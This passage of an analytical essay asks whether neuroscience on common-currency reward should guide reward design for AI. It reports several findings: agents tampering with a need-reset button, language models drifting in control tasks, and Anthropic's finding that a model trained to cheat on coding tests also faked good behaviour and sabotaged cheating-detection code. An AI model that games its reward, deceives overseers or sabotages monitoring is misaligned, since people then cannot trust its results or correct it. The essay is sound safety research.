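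In a later version, the agent had to infer its partner's state from outward expressions. It first learned to read its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. This worked because the researchers gave both agents the same rule for turning internal states into expressions. An AI and a person share no such rule, so designers would need another way to teach an AI what people feel.

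### A button that satisfies every need

No agent can relieve more hunger than it has, so a reward for meeting needs has an upper limit. This is one reason some researchers regard set points as safer goals than quantities an agent could increase forever. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, proposed safety tests based partly on this idea. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, asked whether the limit protects the reward from exploitation.

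In the main task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for finishing is at most 1 and shrinks the longer the agent takes. Metoyer also gave the agent three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The needs grow over time. The drive is the sum of their squares and starts at 0.75. The agent can't earn more than 0.75 in one attempt by relieving its needs. Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero.

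The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 runs with it.

The agents were not following their incentives, since they earned about 0.7 when they could have earned at least 1.46. Metoyer found a route earning that much on each of 200 layouts, and each route included one or two button presses and still reached the goal. The trained agents usually found the key but seldom opened the door, and their moves stayed close to random. The button probably made the needs a poor guide, because an agent that has just reset its needs gains little from touching a key or a door. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs learned the task from the task reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20, and adding the button as well reduced it to 1.

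A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 succeeded. The cap on the reward limited how much an agent could gain by tampering, but a penalty was needed to stop the tampering from ruining the task.

Some agents without the button found another way to exploit their needs. When the needs grew quickly, these agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, which relieved one need but left the other two near their maximum. They ended up far worse off than if they had finished the task. This happened in 18 of 20 runs at one fast growth rate and in none at a slower rate. At an intermediate rate, it happened in 27 of 60 runs, but in none of 60 when Metoyer switched off a routine rescaling step in the learning algorithm. The same reward can therefore lead to different behaviour in different learners, so a designer can't judge a reward by its formula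 alone.

Metoyer's tests bear on safety, since people have long worried that advanced AI might tamper with its own reward. It is unclear whether a larger model would make the same mistake. It might learn the task easily despite the button, or find the button sooner.

### Set points for language models

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, by putting them in charge of simple systems. In one test, the model has to keep a level near its target while random events change it by anything from −5 to +3 on each turn. Each turn, the model chooses how much to add. It earns 1 point for each unit it adds, but when the level is more than 10 from the target, it loses 10 points for each unit of distance. A level 11 too high therefore loses it 110 points a turn. On average, the model needs to add only about 1 unit a turn.

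Other tests involved two such levels, a stock that regrows after each harvest, and two running totals that bring smaller gains as they grow. Each model had ten trials per test. Each trial lasted 100 turns, and the model could see the whole history.

The models often did well for tens of turns and then drifted. Sometimes they kept increasing a level far beyond its target, or pursued one objective and neglected the other. Sometimes they repeated their earlier answers regardless of the result. Pihlakas and Kuriakose present these as safety failures, but they also lowered the models' scores, because the behaviour the researchers wanted was the behaviour that scored best.

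The neglect occurred even though the models saw a separate score for each objective and never a total. Without a version that showed a total, we can't tell whether a single score would have made the neglect better or worse. The models also read the scores as text in a prompt and were not trained on them. The tests are therefore better evidence of how these models follow instructions over a long exchange than of what they would have become under a different reward. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

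### Value-like neurons in language models

Language models may have acquired parts of something like a brain's valuation system, though nobody designed them to have one. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and researchers call each position in the list a neuron. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from one layer's list whether the model would answer a problem correctly. They then removed the inputs that mattered least to the probe, and it still predicted about as well with less than 1% of the neurons left. They called the remaining neurons value neurons.

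"Value" here means the probability that the model will eventually get the answer right. Before the model has written anything, the probe predicts this with modest accuracy. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it wouldn't, the probe rated the first more highly 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Guessing would give 50%, and the length of the question alone gave 62%.

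One model solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers set value neurons making up 1% of a single layer to zero, its accuracy fell to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of neurons at random hardly changed its accuracy. In other tests on one of those layers, removing the value neurons greatly impaired reasoning but left the recall of facts roughly unchanged.

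They call this evidence preliminary. Some of the chosen neurons also carry unusually large numbers, and silencing such neurons might disrupt a model regardless of what they represent. Training the probe on different answers might also select a different set of neurons.

Other neurons seem to track changes in the model's chance of solving the problem. Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each one. This gave the probability of success at each point, and they used the change from one point to the next as a prediction error. A second probe could estimate large changes from a few neurons. One of them peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a mistake. They called these neurons dopamine neurons, by analogy with the brain.

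At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the second probe picked one. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% with a random choice and 67.3% with the best rival method.

The experiments establish less than the names imply. Prediction errors in the brain are thought to drive learning, but the model's weights don't change while it works on a problem, and researchers had to build a probe to use the signal. The value neurons also predict only one kind of success, whereas a common currency would have to compare different kinds, such as a correct proof and a kind reply. If ordinary training produces such signals anyway, designers have less reason to copy them from brains, though they might still use them to monitor a model's predictions.

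### Preferences inferred from choices

Some researchers have looked for a scale that covers many kinds of goods. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with outcomes ranging from sums of money to deaths. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

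Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better and had fewer circular preferences. As with the worms, consistent choices don't prove that anything inside computes utility, but the researchers could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. Some of the implied exchange rates were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value a life in the United States below one in China, and a life in China below one in Pakistan.

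Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such results reveal stable values. They found that the preferences language models express can shift with small changes in how a question is presented. Also, when a model that regards two lives as equally valuable is forced to pick one, a slight wording bias can look like a moral judgement. In the reward theorem's terms, forced choice assumes completeness, so it can't test it.

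Even if the exchange rates are real, they are not evidence about the form of a reward, because the models learned from vast amounts of text before any reward training, and nobody set out to teach them how much a life is worth. A designer who kept the objectives separate during reward training could still get a model that had learned to trade one against another.

### When cheating pays

Reward hacking is scoring well in a way the designer did not intend, as the agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* did. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early in a way that the test software records as a success.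 They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such tricks.

The model learned to cheat, and it also became misaligned in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, co-operated with people who had malicious aims, and pretended to be better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

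One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It went on cheating, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. The researchers think the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that the permission broke this association. The tests rewarded the same tricks with and without the permission, so what the model became depended on how the training presented cheating as well as on the reward.

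This is the most direct evidence here on safety in a large model. It has little to do with the common-currency dispute, because the problem was a faulty measurement: the tests gave full marks for work that nobody had done.

### What separate scores would have changed

Suppose Anthropic's researchers had scored the model separately for passing the tests and for working honestly. The honesty score would have helped if it had detected the cheating, but so would subtracting a penalty for that cheating from a single reward. If the honesty score had missed the cheating, the model could have earned full marks on both scores. The benefit would come from the extra measurement, however the designer combined the results.

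Separate scores would have a clearer advantage for the people monitoring training. In Metoyer's training runs, they would show that the agent satisfied three needs but almost never finished the task, whereas a combined total of about 0.7 might look like partial success at the task. A designer can get this advantage while still training on the sum by recording each score.

Dulberg and colleagues' results suggest that separating objectives might also change what an agent learns, but none of these experiments cleanly tests whether this improves safety. Researchers could test it by adding a button to Dulberg's grid that resets only the need for water. One agent would learn from the sum of the squared deviations, and the other would have a separate learner for each need. In the second agent, pressing the button would stop the water learner from sending the agent to the water, but the other three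 learners would still have an incentive to move it. If the second agent kept meeting its other needs while the first stood pressing the button, that would be a reason to keep the objectives separate during learning, regardless of what neuroscientists conclude from the juice experiments with monkeys.

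## How much a disputed finding should change a reward decision

Researchers have argued about scalar reward while neuroscientists still disagree about how brains compare unlike goods. In 2021, *Reward is enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward in both animals and machines. A squirrel might be maximising how long it survives, and a kitchen robot how healthily its owner eats. In one example, an agent earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and set up a company. The paper suggests that if pursuing a simple reward in a complicated world made animals intelligent, it could do the same for machines.

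This hypothesis treats reward as a single number, which Vamplew and colleagues dispute with other biological evidence. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it has produced animals that pursue many goals. Regulating salt alone involves taste receptors, signals related to swallowing and digestion, and detectors that monitor the blood. Pain requires an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that no single reward signal could cover both. They also point out that the vmPFC gives food a higher value when an animal is hungry. They accept that the region may represent something like a common currency, but they think the changing exchange rate between that currency and the animal's drives limits any account based on a single objective.

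Neither observation rules out a single scale. A formula can subtract 50 points for each minute of pain and 1 point for each hour of hunger, and an agent that follows it will usually relieve the pain first. A change in appetite, like that of the monkeys that became sated, isn't evidence against a single scale either.

Hamidi and Deacon instead cite two findings about dopamine as evidence against scalar reward. Individual dopamine neurons signal feature-specific prediction errors, and several separate pathways carry reward signals from the body to the dopamine system. But the feature-specific errors still add up to a single error, so a defender of scalar reward can accept the first finding. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, start from much the same variety in dopamine signals. They also propose that the brain learns separate values for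 separate kinds of reward, but they argue that it needs "a final scalar variable" to guide choice.

### If the neuroscience had come out the other way

Sutton would probably not change his advice even if experiments showed conclusively that brains never put goods on one scale. In a 2021 interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson for AIhub's *What is AI?*, he explained that *Reward is enough* is about the problem an intelligent agent faces and leaves open how to solve it. Using Marr's levels, he placed reinforcement learning at the level of what a system computes and why. Separate signals in the brain would then be part of one possible solution to the problem. When Hanson suggested that rewards have many dimensions, Sutton replied that he loved the simplicity of a single number and would keep it as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could.

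Vamplew and colleagues say in advance that finding a single global reward signal in the brain would not vindicate the other side, because evolution would have built that signal to serve many objectives. That is reasonable, but it limits how much support they can draw from the biology. They also write that if they are right about vector rewards, animals should show signs of having them, and they present such signs as support. If finding separate signals makes a hypothesis more likely, finding a single signal must make it less likely. When the two results seem about equally probable beforehand, the two changes in confidence should be about the same size. Someone who would hardly change their mind after finding a single signal should therefore gain little confidence from finding separate ones.

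Hamidi and Deacon's main objection, that drives act as limits, would also hold just as strongly if the finding were reversed and every dopamine neuron turned out to fire in unison.

All three parties have other reasons for their advice. Vamplew and colleagues are worried about safety, and compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent agent that enslaves humanity and uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises Silver and his co-authors mostly without using neuroscience. In one of Glukhov's examples, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness might get rid of everything that makes a mess, including the crockery, the pets and the children. Glukhov concludes that designers have to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, because they can't let it learn not to kill by trial and error.

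*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a way for people to steer a reward maximiser, again for reasons unrelated to the brain. Silver and Sutton, who had earlier co-written *Reward is enough*, expect future agents to learn mainly from rewards measured in the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. They admit that pursuing one such signal does not seem to give people an AI they can direct towards whatever they want, so they suggest a learned reward function that combines many signals into a single scalar to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's reported satisfaction would correct it over time.

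### A calculation

Probabilities show how little the common-currency dispute should move a designer. The figures that follow are illustrative. Let H be the claim that scalar reward is adequate for a safe advanced agent, and suppose the designer gives it a probability of 0.40. Let E be the claim that brains use a common currency. Suppose that E has a probability of 0.55 if H is true and 0.50 if H is false. These two figures are close because brains compare options before choosing, whereas reward trains an agent after the event, and because a brain may use a single scale for reasons that don't apply to machines. The overall probability of E is then

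P(E) = 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.52.

If the designer learns for certain that E is true, Bayes's rule gives

P(H given E) = (0.40 × 0.55) / 0.52 ≈ 0.42.

If the designer learns that E is false, their probability for H falls to 0.375. Settling a question that neuroscientists have worked on for decades would therefore change that probability by two or three percentage points.

Real studies do not give certainty. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a dispute over whether dopamine signals prediction errors at all. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues compared the standard theory with a rival in which dopamine prompts an animal to look back for the cause of something important. The rival predicted dopamine release better in all 11 of their experiments. Joe Paton's group ran the same tests and found that versions of the standard theory could explain most of the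 data. Namboodiri worries that the standard theory is flexible enough to fit any result, in which case no result would support it. Samuel Gershman, who defends the standard theory, says he would drop it at once if he saw compelling evidence against it, but he has not seen any.

A contested study of the common currency might therefore raise the designer's confidence in E from 0.52 to 0.60. Assuming that the study bears on H only through E, the new probability of H is

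0.60 × 0.423 + 0.40 × 0.375 ≈ 0.404.

The designer began at 0.400.

An experiment that trained large agents with scalar and vector reward and tested how safely each kind behaves would be much more closely connected to H. If a good result for the scalar agents has a probability of 0.80 when H is true and 0.20 when it is false, learning of that result for certain would raise the probability of H from 0.40 to about 0.73.

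In general, when a study changes someone's confidence in a finding, their confidence in H changes by

(change in confidence in the finding) × [P(H if the finding is true) − P(H if it is false)].

The bracket measures the link between the finding and the decision, and is about 0.05 for the common currency and 0.58 for the safety test. If the safety test were as controversial as the brain study and raised confidence in its result by the same eight points, from 0.44 to 0.52, H would still rise to about 0.45. That is twice as much as a perfect study of the common currency would change it. Better electrodes and more monkeys can improve only the first factor, not the bracket.

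Someone may believe the link is stronger. If E had a probability of 0.70 under H and 0.40 otherwise, certainty about E would raise the probability of H to 0.54, and the contested study would raise it to 0.42. But that person would have to defend the 0.70 and 0.40, which express a bridge premise about why brains and machines should be alike in this respect. More OFC recordings would not show whether that premise was true.

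### Whether the choice would change

A shift in probability is useful to a designer only if it could change their choice. Suppose that scalar reward, which is simpler to train with, gains the designer 1 unit if it is adequate and loses 1 unit if it isn't, while keeping the objectives separate yields 0 either way. Scalar reward is then the better choice only if the probability of H is above 0.5. At 0.40, the designer keeps the objectives separate. A definitive answer about the common currency would move the probability to either 0.42 or 0.375. The designer would make the same choice in both cases, so the answer would have no value for this decision.

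The safety test could change the choice. If the scalar agents did well on it, scalar reward would bring an average of 0.73 − 0.27, or about 0.45 units. The chance of that result is 44%, so the test is worth about 0.20 units. Giving up more than that to run it would be a mistake.

If an inadequate scalar reward would cause a loss of 4 units instead of 1, the designer should use a scalar reward only when H is above 0.80, and one good result would no longer be enough. A second independent test with an equally good result would raise H to about 0.91, so the designer would need to plan for both tests from the start.

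The neuroscience could change the decision in some cases. With a possible gain of 1 and a possible loss of 0.7, the designer should switch to scalar reward when the probability of H exceeds about 0.41, and learning that E is true would raise it just past that threshold. But a designer so close to the threshold does about equally well with either choice, so learning whether E is true would be worth about 0.01 units.

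### What brains are good for

These calculations concern one claim about brains and one decision. Brain research is more useful when designers are looking for new ideas, because an idea can work even if the theory that inspired it is wrong. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes three ways to find out what brains learn to optimise. Researchers could train artificial networks on different tasks and see which tasks produce brain-like internal representations. They could work backwards from the brain's reward systems, using what is known about reinforcement learning. Or they could catalogue evolutionarily ancient drives and build them into agents. Objectives are attractive to borrow because, unlike a brain's wiring, they can be written down without reference to the hardware.

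*Reward Bases* turns an idea from the brain into an algorithm that lets an agent adapt instantly when its reward function changes, without having to plan ahead. The algorithm learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights the values by what the agent currently needs. The paper also reports that, consistent with its model, some dopamine neurons responded more to errors in predicting one type of reward than another.

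Mahajan and Seymour identify a weakness in the basic version of this algorithm. Its values depend on the agent's current behavior. If the agent pursues one juice for a long time, its estimates for the other get worse, and it can't switch back smoothly when priorities change.

Mahajan and Seymour also criticise the learning method behind Dulberg and colleagues' agent with four learners. In their example, an agent makes two moves and values two juices equally. Going left is worth 3.5 and going right 4.5. But when a separate learner estimates the best outcome for each juice and the agent adds the estimates, both directions come out at 5. Each estimate assumes that the later move will suit that learner's juice, but the agent can make only one later move. Mahajan and Seymour propose penalising the agent for departing from a default policy, and they prove that separately learned values can then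 combine correctly. Dopamine research prompted these designs, but a two-move problem was enough to expose the flaw without any neural data.

Neuroscientists also borrow ideas from AI. DeepMind (2020) reported that a technique from artificial reinforcement learning might explain several puzzling features of dopamine signals. A designer who cited the dopamine findings as support for the technique would need to remember that it had already improved learning in machines.

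Brains can also provide evidence that something is learnable. Byrnes notes that small groups of people can invent grammatical languages from scratch, so a learner does not need a library of text to acquire grammar. A single good example refutes any theory on which no learner could do this. That evidence is far stronger than the evidence in the common-currency calculation, because the example has zero probability under the theory.

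The discussion below *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, includes the case of a captured revolutionary who dies under torture rather than reveal a secret. One commenter suggests that evolution hard-wired part of human motivation to care about the state of the world, in a way that can resist further change. Byrnes thinks ordinary rewards are enough to explain the case. The person wants the pain to end but also wants to be admired for staying silent, and does whatever seems most motivating overall. On either account, an agent that learns from reward can hold to a commitment despite severe pain. The case doesn't show how to make an agent do so reliably, or how to choose the commitment.

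Findings about brains matter most for an agent built to work like one. Byrnes distinguishes these agents from language models: their behaviour would come almost entirely from reinforcement learning, while language models get most of their tendencies from human text. A close copy of a brain would probably share its weaknesses, such as preferences that shift with the available options, and the designer could test for them in advance.

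Such predictions require a good account of the mechanism. Another participant asks Byrnes what stops people from forming a group and admiring one another as much as possible, which anyone planning to give an AI a drive for admiration would need to know. Byrnes has some ideas, but says he can't answer with full confidence because he doesn't yet fully understand human social instincts.

### Evidence for each decision

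Reward specification involves several decisions, and evidence that is decisive for one may be irrelevant to another.

| Decision | Evidence that should govern it | What brain research can add |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent serves and what earns reward | Ethical argument and the wishes of those affected | Help in interpreting what people want |
| One number or several | The structure of the designer's preferences, then trials of both forms | Very little, unless the agent is brain-like |
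| Exchange rates between objectives | Choices and feedback from people who will live with the results | A possible check on noisy ratings |
| Hard limits | The harm at stake, the law and attempts to make the agent break them | Examples of how limits fail |
| Learning algorithm and intermediate rewards | Experiments on the agent itself | Candidate designs |
| Social drives | Ethical judgement, then tests of behaviour towards others | Possible mechanisms and side effects |
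| Monitoring and correction | Whether people can detect and fix bad trade-offs | Ideas for what to measure |

Setting exchange rates between objectives requires ethical and legal judgment, though it can look like a technical matter. A self-driving car has to balance travel time and energy against possible harm to its passengers, other people, animals and property. Vamplew and colleagues point out that its engineers are unlikely to be experts in ethics or law, and may not bear responsibility for how the car is used. Other people must therefore decide what trade-offs the car makes, and they need to understand the options clearly. They could not learn from vmPFC recordings how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable in return for a faster journey.

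For hard limits, the most useful evidence often comes from the place where the agent will work. Glukhov notes that when a family with a kitchen robot gets a parakeet or has a baby, somebody has to check that the old restrictions still work. In an electricity market, software that trades a household's solar power might earn more by making deceptive bids. Vamplew and colleagues consider this unacceptable even if it maximizes the reward. The designer learns about such problems by reading the market's rules and testing the software in that market.

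Designers will not foresee every trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, they want the system to ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot is flying straight into the machinery, the system must act at once and report what it did, so that people can review the decision and adjust the trade-off. They argue that an agent with separate objectives makes this easier, because it can show which objectives were in conflict and what a different balance would have produced. They concede that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complicated for them to follow.

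Engineers can test whether separate objectives help overseers. They could give reviewers records of many such incidents, some from agents that learned from a vector and others from agents that learned from a sum but logged every component. If reviewers spotted bad trade-offs equally often with both, better oversight would not be a reason to train on the vector.
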